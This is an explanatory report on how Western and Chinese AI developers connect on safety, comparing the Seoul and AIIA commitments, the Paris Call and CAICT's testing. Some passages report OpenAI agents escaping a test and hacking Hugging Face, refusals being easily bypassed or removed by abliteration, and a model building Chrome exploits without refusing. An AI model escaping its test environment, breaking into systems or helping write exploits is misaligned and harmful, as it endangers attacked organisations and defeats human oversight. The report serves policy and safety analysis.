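# Safety contacts and commitments between Western and Chinese AI companies

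## Which companies are involved, and what could link them?

Frontier developers are the companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. There are only a few, and nearly all are American or Chinese. Their models write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer, and the same abilities help people who want to break into networks or make weapons. American and Chinese models pose much the same risks. But the companies operate under different laws, and their governments treat AI as a contest, so the developers have few ways to talk to each other about safety, and most existing links between them are indirect.

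### The developers

| Developer | Home | Main models | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | US | GPT | Maker of ChatGPT |
| Anthropic | US | Claude | Former OpenAI staff founded it in 2021 |
| Google DeepMind | US and UK | Gemini | Google's AI laboratory |
| Meta | US | Llama, Muse | Owner of Facebook and Instagram |
| Microsoft | US | Phi, MAI | Software and cloud company, major investor in OpenAI |
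| xAI | US | Grok | Elon Musk founded it in 2023 |
| Mistral | France | Mistral, Magistral | Paris start-up |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen | Online retail and cloud group |
| DeepSeek | China | DeepSeek | Offshoot of a hedge fund |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | GLM | University spin-off |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi | Beijing start-up |
| MiniMax | China | MiniMax | Shanghai start-up |
| Baidu | China | Ernie | Search engine company |
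| Tencent | China | Hunyuan | Games company and owner of WeChat |
| ByteDance | China | Doubao, Seed | The company behind TikTok |
| Huawei | China | Pangu | Maker of telecoms equipment and AI chips |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | China | Intern | State-backed research institute |

Z.ai still appears in many documents as Zhipu. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019, and in January 2026 it became the first major Chinese AI developer to go public, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's office for testing AI models. Unlike the others, the Shanghai AI Laboratory is not a company, but it trains its own models and appears in many of the same places.

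The table leaves out some newer entrants, including Amazon and the phone maker Xiaomi. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) lists Xiaomi among the rivals that Moonshot's latest model overtook in October. The best open American model of December 2026 came from Amazon.

### Open and closed models

A model's weights are the billions of numbers set during training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Some developers offer closed models, keeping the weights on their own servers and selling access through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter. The press often calls these models open-source, but "open-weight" is more exact because the developer may still keep the training data and code private.

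ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) described most American frontier models as closed, while Chinese companies pursue wide adoption of cheaper, open ones. In a list of models running to December 2025, Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, recorded open weights for the main models of DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, and only API access for those of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. There are plenty of exceptions to this national split. Alibaba had opened much of its Qwen family but kept the large Qwen3-Max closed, and OpenAI had published the open-weight gpt-oss-120b alongside its closed models. Mistral had released both open and closed models, and Meta had built its reputation among developers on the open Llama models.

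Giving away an expensive AI model can make commercial sense. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, it had far too little computing capacity to meet demand and stopped taking new subscribers after three days. Krywko (2026) pointed out in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that published weights let other organisations host the model on their own machines, so K3 could spread well beyond what Moonshot could serve.

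### How far apart the two sides are

The most recent measurement dates from 3 December 2026. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, took each leading open-weight model's score on an index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis and found the first day a publicly available closed model had scored as high. The best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, a closed model from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 led the whole field at 368. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind the closed models, about three months further behind than Kimi.

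These figures compare products, but Raschka noted that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they keep private. The lag also depends on the starting date used. Kimi's lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until the next release. But *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) records that Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, and counting from that date reduces the lag to 52 days.

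Other measures give longer gaps. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. It also found that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, regardless of country. CAISI judged GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from December 2025. Two months before that release, CAISI had tested DeepSeek's V4 and found it about eight months behind the US frontier, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

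Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound much smaller. Caixin Global (2026) reported a difference of 2.7 per cent between the top American and Chinese models, from Stanford University's annual AI Index, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3 per cent in October. The percentage is the difference in the models' scores, while the gap in months is how long the follower took to close that difference. By Raschka's numbers, Kimi K3.1 Pro was both 8 per cent below the leader and three months behind.

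For safety, hacking ability matters more than the overall score, and the lag there is somewhat longer. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from half a year earlier. A British government institute had earlier estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten at the start of 2025, The Decoder reported. If the lag stays in this range, a dangerous skill that first appears in a closed American model will be available in a free model within a year, probably sooner.

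### Why one company's failure is the other side's problem

The first possible link is a dangerous model that people copy worldwide. A developer can switch off a closed model or patch it overnight, but it can't recall weights that thousands of people have saved. If a Chinese or American company publishes the weights of a model that gives real help with malware, and its safety training turns out to be weak, criminals in the other country can use the copies just as effectively.

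CAISI's test of GLM-5.2 illustrates how weak such training can be. The model refused most openly malicious requests, but it never refused when testers gave it ten tasks that involved building working attacks on flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It also answered sensitive biological questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. Anyone who hosts the weights can remove the refusals entirely, so CAISI treated its results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

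Moonshot took another approach with Kimi K3.1 Pro. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. This seems better for an open model than training it to refuse, because users would have to train the missing skill back in, which should cost more than removing a refusal. It also means that people in America depend on a decision Moonshot made in Beijing.

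A government could also blame a cyberattack on the wrong state. *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reports that in July 2026 some 700 OpenAI agents (AI programs that act on their own over many steps) hacked Hugging Face, the platform where developers share open models. The agents had got loose during a test. Hugging Face has its headquarters in New York, so nobody was likely to take the break-in for an act of war. If the same agents had broken into a Chinese electricity company, officials in Beijing would have seen an intrusion from American servers and had little time to decide whether anyone had ordered it.

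Xiao, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, warned in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) that strategic distrust may leave a government unable to tell a technical failure from a deliberate attack before it retaliates. Engineers at the company whose agents escaped would be best placed to explain the accident, but they would need someone on the other side who believed them.

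In the remaining case, competitors cut their tests to keep up with each other. Testing takes time and staff, and a company that holds a model back for two months may lose customers to a rival. If developers expect the other side to rush, even those that would rather not test less have a reason to do so. This is an argument from incentives and is harder to document than a break-in, though evidence of the pressure is easy to find. President Trump has repeatedly declared that the nation leading in AI "wins", ABC News reported, and has warned that regulation would help China.

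How strong the pressure should be is debatable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that the company had slowed its own development before and would do so again. Roytburg (2026) observed in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that his statement undercuts the usual claim that nobody can leave the race.

In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argued that the size of today's gap matters less than how it would change if American companies slowed down. They divided Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part that derives from the United States, for example through smuggled chips or distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). The larger the American-derived part, the less a careful American company would have to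 fear from pausing, because a follower that learns mostly from the leader can catch up if the leader stops but would find it hard to pull far ahead. Nobody outside the Chinese companies knows how large each part is.

### Talks between the governments

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but did not hold another for more than two years. Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume talks. The first session took place in September, around a meeting in New York between the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, at which the American side proposed that each country notify the other of serious AI incidents. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November 2026, with AI among the subjects. Lim and Kok noted that the September plan gave private companies no role. Xiao described the underlying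 difficulty as an "expertise-authority gap", in which governments have the power to manage a crisis but much of the knowledge about frontier models sits in companies, universities and specialist safety groups.

### Five kinds of link

What might connect the companies themselves falls into five kinds, and they differ a good deal in what can pass through them.

Companies can make public promises without any contact with each other. A company announces what it will test for and what it will do if it finds something dangerous, as developers did in the Seoul Commitments of May 2024 and 17 Chinese companies did that December through an industry alliance. Such promises can give companies a common vocabulary and outsiders a standard to hold them to. But companies can't use them to tell each other about a flaw in a particular model, and a company that keeps its word has no direct way of knowing whether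 its rival does.

Personal contact can link the companies. Two researchers who meet at a conference may discuss a failed experiment, or a worry that neither would put in print, and afterwards each knows whom to call. But such ties depend on visas, travel budgets and a willingness to take risks. Xiao wrote that Chinese and American researchers had fewer and fewer chances to meet directly, and called for online venues or meetings in third countries, where experts could take part without harming their employers or their own future travel.

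Joint membership means that companies from both sides belong to the same industry body or send people to the same standards committee. This gives them a standing reason to meet and a text to negotiate, which can keep them talking when relations are bad. It is a good way to share definitions and test methods but not urgent warnings, because committees work over months or years and their members come to settle general rules, with little reason to discuss recent problems at their own firms.

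Published work, including papers, test sets and open model weights, carries the most technical detail, and people can use it without contacting the author. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 by downloading it and running it on its own servers rather than using Z.ai's service. During the Hugging Face break-in, the company's team used an open Chinese model after safeguards on closed American models blocked its requests for help, chief executive Clément Delangue told the Security Council, according to Roytburg. Xiao identified the Chinese model as one of Z.ai's. A Chinese developer's work thus helped to contain an American developer's accident, apparently without the two companies needing to contact each other. But publication doesn't give the companies a way to talk to each other, and attackers can download the same models as defenders.

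Commercial links include selling access to a model, hosting a rival's model on a cloud service, and investment. A contract can require a customer to follow safety rules, and a support desk can pass on bug reports that would never reach diplomats. According to ABC News, Chinese models have gained ground with American businesses. Anthropic and OpenAI each restrict access to their models in China. Commercial ties can also end abruptly. Alibaba banned its staff from using Anthropic's Claude after China's national vulnerability database listed what it described as a backdoor in the model.

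## What have the companies promised on safety?

Developers on both sides have made public safety promises, though mostly in separate documents. By February 2025, twenty companies, three of them Chinese, had signed the Seoul Commitments, the main international text. The AIIA Commitments, the main Chinese text, have 17 signers, all from China. Only Z.ai, MiniMax and 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, signed both. Both texts are voluntary. They differ most on what a company does after a bad test result. Only the Seoul Commitments include a promise to stop if the company cannot make a model safe enough.

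### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the commitments on 21 May 2024, the opening day of an AI summit in Seoul. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the first 16 signers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, G42, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, Naver, OpenAI, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates, xAI and Zhipu (now called Z.ai), the only Chinese company among them.

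Their central promise was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which took place in Paris in February 2025. In a safety framework, a developer explains which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The full text of the commitments has eight numbered paragraphs under three outcomes and is available in AGORA's archive copy of the British original, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

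The first outcome is that companies manage their risks. A signer assesses a frontier model before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. It sets thresholds, the levels at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless reduced, and explains with examples how it chose them. It then describes the safeguards that will keep the model below those levels and the procedure it will follow if the model reaches one. If no safeguard can keep the risk below the threshold, the company will, "in the extreme", "not develop or deploy a model or system at all".

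The second outcome is accountability inside the company, which has to assign people, responsibilities and enough money to the work. The third is transparency. Companies tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase the risk or give away commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They share more sensitive details with "trusted actors", including the government of the country where they are headquartered. Under this arrangement, OpenAI's confidential findings would go to Washington and Z.ai's to Beijing, with no provision for either company to see the other's. In the preamble, the companies promise "to work toward information sharing", but they don't specify with whom or about what.

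Companies also have a lot of freedom in writing their thresholds. They can base them on a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards or the setting in which people use the model, as long as someone can check whether the model has crossed the threshold. Two signers could meet this condition with thresholds that nobody can compare. Zeng Yi, director of the Center for Long-term AI in China, raised this problem on the day of the announcement and asked for thresholds that are compatible across companies and countries.

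MLex (2025) reported that four more companies joined the Seoul commitments on 7 February 2025, days before the Paris summit: the chip designer Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic, MiniMax and 01.AI. Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent did not join. Scott Singer, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, wrote in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (2025) that the creators of the Seoul text had approached Chinese companies before the 2024 summit. A lack of invitations therefore can't fully explain why these five companies didn't join.

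### The AIIA Commitments

Most large Chinese developers made their promises at home. On 24 December 2024, 17 companies endorsed a set of Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments from the AIIA, an industry alliance under the guidance of China's technology ministry, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). (Concordia AI is a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety and governance.) The six commitments, which AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) gives in English, are as follows:

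1. Name a person responsible for AI safety, set up a specialist team, define "realistic safety risk baselines" and manage risks throughout development and deployment. Companies also take "appropriate" safety measures when they release open-source models.
2. Have red-teaming experts (people who deliberately try to make a model misbehave) test each model before its release or update. For large models, the tests concentrate on understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on fields such as education, healthcare, finance and law.
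3. Protect training data against poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or harmful examples, and protect users' data with encryption and access controls.
4. Monitor the software and hardware that run the models, try regularly to break into them, and have a plan for emergencies.
5. Disclose safety measures, and tell the public what a model can do, where it falls short and what risks it carries.
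6. Research the safety of new applications, including "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied intelligence (AI that acts through robots), and publish the findings.

The English list of signers is a machine translation of registered company names, and some are hard to recognise. "Beijing DeepQuest AI Basic Technology Research" is DeepSeek, "Shanghai Xiyu Technology" is MiniMax, "Beijing Zero One Everything Technology" is 01.AI, and "Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology" is Z.ai. ByteDance is listed under its cloud business, Volcano Engine. The other 12 signers are Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, the payments company Ant Group, the security firm 360, the speech-recognition company iFlytek, the image-recognition companies SenseTime and Megvii, the business software maker 4Paradigm, and two state-owned telephone operators, China Mobile and China Telecom (through its AI subsidiary).

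Moonshot is notably absent from both the AIIA and Seoul lists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still counted 17 Chinese signers, China Daily reported. But a missing signature is weak evidence about how a company behaves. Moonshot reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing the weights, although no pledge obliged it to.

Voluntary pledges can also turn into law in China. Singer pointed out that an AIIA pledge and recommendations from 2019 and 2020 laid the groundwork for Chinese regulation of recommendation algorithms and deepfakes.

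### The two texts side by side

| Subject | Seoul Commitments | AIIA Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for severe and novel threats | By specialist testers, before each release or update |
| Transparency | Public reports on capabilities, limits and proper uses; sensitive details to trusted actors such as the home government | Public information on safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks |
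| Thresholds | Published levels of intolerable risk, with reasons and examples | "Realistic safety risk baselines", with no duty to publish them |
| Stopping rule | No development or deployment if risks stay above the thresholds | None |
| Data security | No clause on training data or users' data | Checks for poisoned data, encryption, access controls |
| Infrastructure security | Protection of unreleased weights against hackers and insiders | Monitoring of software and hardware, penetration tests, emergency plans |
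| Open-source models | No separate clause | "Appropriate safety measures" |
| Deadline | Safety framework due by February 2025 | None |

The AIIA signers promised more on ordinary security. Their commitments also include a clause on open-source releases, which the Seoul text lacks even though Meta and Mistral were among its first signers. But the clause requires little, since "appropriate" could mean almost anything. CAICT, the ministry think tank that runs the AIIA's secretariat, returned to the subject in July 2025 with an Open-Source Safety Initiative for Large Models. Its partners included Ant Group and the British Standards Institution, according to City News Service's *Open source safety initiatives unveiled as AI agents enter everyday business* (2025). The initiative called on developers to establish safety standards and secure open-source infrastructure, but it did not specify what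 to test before publishing weights.

Only the Seoul text mentions severe threats, although Singer described both texts as promising red-teaming to identify them. The AIIA commitment is about performance, safety and reliability, and it names only everyday fields. A company could keep that commitment by testing how well its model answers medical and legal questions, without checking whether the model helps someone grow a pathogen.

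The "baselines" in the first AIIA commitment are not equivalent to thresholds. The Chinese phrase is closer to "baselines that fit actual needs", and companies don't have to publish or justify them, so outsiders can't tell whether a given baseline concerns a severe risk such as bioweapons or a minor one such as rude answers. Concordia AI also judged that the Seoul text put more emphasis on defining critical thresholds than the AIIA commitments did.

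### Why the missing stopping rule matters

Suppose a company tests an open-weight model before release and finds that it gives amateurs real help in making a pathogen. Engineers train the model to refuse, but testers easily get around the refusals. A company that signed the Seoul commitments should already have published a threshold for this kind of help, and it has promised not to release the model if safeguards can't keep it below that threshold. A company that signed the AIIA commitments has promised to run tests, have a process for reducing risks, take appropriate measures and inform the public about the model's limits, but it could do all of this and still release the model.

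The gap is more serious for open models than for closed ones. A company cannot recall weights once it has published them, so it makes its last real safety decision before the release. Most of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese, and most of them have promised nothing about that decision.

A common stopping rule could also reduce the pressure to race. A developer considering whether to hold back a dangerous model will want to know whether its rivals would do the same after the same finding. A common rule would at least mean they had publicly committed to it. Otherwise, an American company can reasonably suspect that holding back would only give DeepSeek or Alibaba more time.

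The Seoul rule is softer than it first appears, because each company chooses its own thresholds, judges its own safeguards, and may change its approach later if it explains the change publicly. A company that badly wants to release a model can probably persuade itself that the remaining risk is tolerable. But it has already published its thresholds, so employees, journalists and governments can ask why if it changes them.

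Separately from the AIIA text, Chinese companies must register public chatbots and image generators with the government and give officials access to a model before its launch. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* (2025) counted 302 registered systems by the end of 2024. The state can therefore stop a launch even if the company won't. But the assessment concentrates on political content, discrimination and commercial violations, so a model could presumably pass while being very useful to a hacker.

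Singer suggested that the drafters may have left the rule out because red lines seemed too restrictive when Beijing wanted to show that it would not overregulate AI, after its earlier crackdown on technology companies. The omission may also have a more ordinary explanation, since leading American companies left much the same gap in their own first round of safety pledges, made to the White House in 2023. *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation, noted that those pledges did not explain how red-teaming results would affect decisions about deployment.

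### Was the Chinese text modelled on Seoul?

Singer thought the similar promises and sometimes identical language gave good reason to believe that the Seoul text had directly inspired the AIIA Commitments. The circumstances support this. The Chinese text came seven months after the Seoul one, Z.ai had signed both, and other Chinese companies knew of the Seoul text because its creators had approached them. CAICT was also following Western safety work closely. According to Concordia AI, when CAICT asked the signers to share their methods for evaluating risk, it referred to the safety frameworks of two Western companies, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy.

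The wording is weaker evidence. The closest parallels are the promises to red-team models, report their capabilities and limitations, and use AI to address major problems. The Seoul text puts all three in its preamble, in a list of current best practices, much of which predates Seoul. The UK government described the Seoul commitments as building on the American pledges of 2023, among others. According to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Biden makes new deal with leading AI companies*, those pledges already included developing AI to help address "society's greatest challenges". The Seoul signers changed this to "the world's greatest challenges". The AIIA text refers to challenges "faced by society", which is slightly closer to the American wording.

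The drafters in Beijing very probably knew the Seoul text, but "modelled on Seoul" is too strong. The AIIA signers did not take on the thresholds, the published framework or the stopping rule, which were the new parts of the Seoul text. The two documents mostly share older good practice, and one translated phrase can't settle where a document came from.

Singer also hoped that more Chinese companies would join the Seoul Commitments at the Paris summit and help build an international consensus among developers. Two more Chinese companies joined, but neither was among the largest.

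China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) raised a different objection to Singer's argument, that the shared words may not mean the same thing. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, and officials also use it for political security. Under a standard that took effect in November 2025, developers must test their models with a bank of at least 2,000 questions. The standard lists 31 main risks, starting with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 AIIA signers contributed to it. A Chinese company that reports thorough red-teaming may therefore be describing tests for political content, such as what its chatbot tells people about Taiwan.

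This is a good reason to ask any signer what it tested for, but it doesn't show that the AIIA pledge is mainly about censorship. The standard came from the internet regulator, while the pledge came from an alliance under the technology ministry. It is also unsurprising that large companies helped draft rules that would bind them. CAICT's references to the OpenAI and Anthropic frameworks, which both deal with catastrophic risks, also count against a purely political reading.

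### Later Chinese pledges

CAICT presented a revised text on 26 July 2025 at WAIC, the yearly AI conference in Shanghai, under the name of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese institutions that acts as a counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA's *China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework* (2025) keeps the first five commitments almost word for word, and the changes are in the last two.

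The drafters replaced the sixth commitment's sentence on bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in agents and robots with one about people abusing AI in frontier fields and preventing such abuse in "high-risk scenarios". This brings the Chinese text closer to the severe misuse that worried the Seoul signers. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) describes the new version as slightly expanded, with marginally more emphasis on international cooperation and on preventing frontier risks. That is right about misuse, but the new version is weaker on loss of control, because the deleted sentence was the only one that touched on AI systems escaping human control and the drafters added nothing on that subject.

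The seventh commitment, which is new, is to take part in global dialogues on AI safety and contribute to the exchange of experience and best practices in identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. A Chinese safety researcher can now cite it when asking for permission to meet foreign colleagues. However, it covers general experience, and it would be hard to interpret it as covering a warning about a flaw in a particular model. CAICT seems to have had foreign readers in mind elsewhere too. In the English version, self-discipline helps to gain "the trust of the international community", while the Chinese version mentions only the trust of society.

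It is less clear which companies back the revision. Elmgren and colleagues wrote that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent from this second round. A reader commented below their article that no company had signed the revision yet, because it was a plan for future work. CAICT's announcement partly supports the reader. It describes the framework as an initiative of CnAISDA's members, and the founding members were universities, state-backed laboratories and think tanks. DeepSeek's absence is therefore probably weak evidence of its attitude to safety.

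Pledges covered AI agents again in early February 2026, when 13 Chinese companies signed agent safety commitments led by the AIIA, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #26*. Soon afterward, an agent program called OpenClaw spread so fast in China that several government bodies issued warnings about it. In July 2026, Baidu, Tencent, Alibaba, Volcano Engine and 27 other companies signed another agent pact, this time with the China Internet Association. TechNode's *Chinese internet firms sign AI agent data protection pact* (2026) describes that pact as covering how agents collect and use personal data, which is a separate matter from keeping them under control.

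### The Paris Call

No Chinese company signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which French President Emmanuel Macron launched on 9 November 2026. *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. A day later, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) listed nine companies, without Japan's Sakana AI, and nine countries, up from six. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Chinese and American governments did not sign, and neither did Google or Meta. The declaration remained open to new signatures.

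The Paris document cites the Seoul Commitments as part of its basis, but the three Chinese companies that have signed those commitments did not sign it. The Paris signers promised less than the Seoul signers in some ways, because they agreed on no thresholds or shared limits on risk. However, the developers among them committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. They also acknowledged the danger of abliteration, a technique that removes a model's refusals by altering its weights. The Chinese companies that publish the strongest open-weight models did not take part.

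The Paris Call also goes further than the earlier pledges on contact between companies. Its signers recognised the value of sharing timely information, including "between AI companies", about serious cyber incidents and incidents in which developers lose control of an AI system. They agreed only to explore whether a mechanism for this would help. If they set one up, OpenAI could use it to warn Anthropic or Mistral about an escaped agent, but it would still need another way to reach Z.ai or Alibaba.

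## Who checks the promises, and have they been kept?

No outside body can force the companies to keep either set of promises. In China, CAICT collects reports from signatories of the AIIA Commitments and tests some of their models, but it rarely reveals which ones did badly. The Seoul Commitments have no inspector, so outside groups have done most of the checking. Both sides have a poor record so far. Z.ai promised in Seoul to publish a safety framework by February 2025 and had not done so by June 2026. The leading American developers published theirs, but several have since weakened the part about stopping.

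### The alliance, the think tank and the ministry

The AIIA began in October 2017 as a tool of industrial policy. *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance* (Luong and Arnold, 2021) traced the alliance's founding to institutions led by four government bodies: the state planning commission, the science ministry, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology and the internet regulator. Companies made up 511 of its 567 listed members in March 2020, but state-owned companies and government bodies held nearly half of the 28 places in the top tier. The alliance has also helped the state pick start-ups for funding. The winner of its 2018 medical AI competition received about $75,000 in cash, $905,000 in research subsidies and $3 million from a state-backed fund.

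By February 2026 the alliance had 1,439 members and 45 working groups, according to *China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance 16th Plenary Meeting in 2026* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standard-setting. The working groups gather views from companies and officials and publish white papers on subjects such as standards and regulation. At the February meeting, an official from the industry ministry listed its priorities, starting with AI chips and industrial models and ending with security tools and self-regulation. The alliance works on safety, but its main job is to help Chinese AI companies grow.

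The same few people are involved throughout the system. CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. Wei Kai, who directs CAICT's AI institute, presented the alliance's annual report in February 2026. Elmgren and colleagues also list him as one of CnAISDA's leaders.

CnAISDA has a different job from the alliance. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) described it as a coalition that represents China abroad and advises the government. Its members include CAICT, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. In 2025 it had no staff or budget of its own, and its exact relationship to the government was unclear, although an official from the planning commission had publicly confirmed state backing. CnAISDA can introduce a foreign company to the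 right people, but it doesn't test models itself, so any check on a Chinese company's promises has to come from a member such as CAICT.

Companies have some reason to take the alliance's voluntary texts seriously, because its earlier pledge on self-discipline contributed to China's rules on algorithms and deepfakes. That pledge began as a draft in May 2019, and members and the public had a month to comment, according to New America's *Translation* (2019). A company that signs today may see early what the law will require, and perhaps help shape it.

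### Can foreign companies take part?

Foreign companies could join the AIIA in 2020, at least through subsidiaries. Luong and Arnold counted 27 foreign-owned companies and one joint venture among its members. It is unclear whether any Western frontier developer belongs today or has sent anyone to a meeting. None was among the first 17 signers of the AIIA Commitments. When CAICT opened registration for its 2026 safety tests, it invited Chinese companies, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. (ChinAI is a newsletter in which the political scientist Jeffrey Ding translates Chinese writing on AI.)

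Foreign organisations have found it easier to work with the alliance or CAICT as partners. The GSMA, the global trade body for mobile phone operators, signed an agreement with the AIIA in Shanghai in June 2025. GSMA (2025) described plans to share expertise, examples of AI in use and results from pilot projects, but mentioned no work on safety. A month later, CAICT's open-source safety initiative had two non-Chinese partners, the British Standards Institution and the UN's industrial development agency. Wei Kai also co-leads a programme of the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led international body, with John Higgins of the Global Digital Foundation. World Internet Conference (2025) lists the American chip company AMD and Arm's Chinese affiliate among the members taking part, alongside Alibaba and Baidu.

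Such contact could show a Western developer what CAICT tests for, what Chinese companies consider normal practice, and which voluntary rules might become binding. The developer would also get to know the officials who would probably hear first about a serious problem with a Chinese model.

The main risk is that talking to the alliance comes close to talking to the Chinese state. According to ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*, CAICT's 2025 report on AI safety governance, published in January 2026, had four authors, with ties to CAICT, the alliance, the industry ministry and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. In 2020 the alliance's vice-chairs included China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state-owned company that had worked with the alliance on a competition promoting "military-civil integration". CAICT runs a database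 of AI vulnerabilities that collects reports from security companies and independent researchers. A Western company that reported an unpatched flaw there would be giving it to a ministry's think tank. Explaining how it tests its models would be much less risky, especially if it has already published its methods.

A warning might not reach many companies in any case. The same governance report, CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2025), said that Chinese companies had no shared system for exchanging information about flaws, incidents and defences. Most companies that ran into a problem had trouble learning from others that had already faced it.

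### What the signers disclosed

CAICT follows up on the AIIA Commitments by asking signers what they have done. In July 2025, seven months after the first 17 companies signed, 18 companies, including at least one newcomer, described 43 safety practices on a public website. The practices covered safety teams, risk management plans, risk baselines, red-teaming methods and emergency procedures. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed.

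Having the answers in one place is useful, but the 18 companies reported only 43 practices, or two or three each, for a text with six commitments. The companies also chose what to report, so one could describe its data encryption in detail and leave out whether it had ever tested if its models would help with weapons. CAICT presented verification as a future task, and said industry could use tests, supervised trials and outside partners to check that disclosures are true and that the measures work. The same report thanks Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent for their help, which is normal for an industry study but awkward when the publisher is also supposed to check on those companies.

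Chinese regulators don't fill this gap. Zhang Linghan, who directs an AI governance institute at the China University of Political Science and Law, said in an interview summarised by ChinAI that the rules for frontier AI don't require regular red-teaming. According to Zhang, the rules depend mainly on researchers behaving ethically and reporting problems to the government in time.

Elmgren and colleagues implied that DeepSeek dropped out of the revised commitments of July 2025, but one reader thought it never had the chance to sign them. The reader added that DeepSeek had disclosed its practices under the original text that same month. If so, DeepSeek was still taking part in the scheme when it supposedly left.

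DeepSeek most likely never had a second text to sign, though CAICT's wording leaves some doubt. When CAICT announced the CnAISDA framework, it promised to work with "signing companies" to carry it out, without saying which text they had signed. But its report six months later gave a count of signers only for the original commitments. A second signature would not have shown how DeepSeek has acted since.

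### CAICT's tests

CAICT launched its AI Safety Benchmark, a set of tests run through the AIIA, in April 2024. More than 30 organisations contributed, and it now has over a million test items. The first version included tests of whether a model seeks power or shows hostility to humanity, but the results CAICT published in 2025 were much narrower. Its May 2025 update covered only hallucination, where a model states false things as fact, and all 15 models tested did this more than 10 per cent of the time.

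A round in July 2025 came closer to the risks that worry foreign developers. CAICT tested the security of 15 models when writing code: two from DeepSeek, nine from Alibaba's Qwen family and four from Z.ai's GLM family. For its coding tests, CAICT takes pieces of real open-source software and builds malicious requests around them, using 13 methods of attack and nine programming languages. According to ChinAI, the 15 models received these grades:

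| Risk grade | Models |
|---|---|
| Controllable | 1 |
| Low | 3 |
| Medium | 9 |
| High | 2 |

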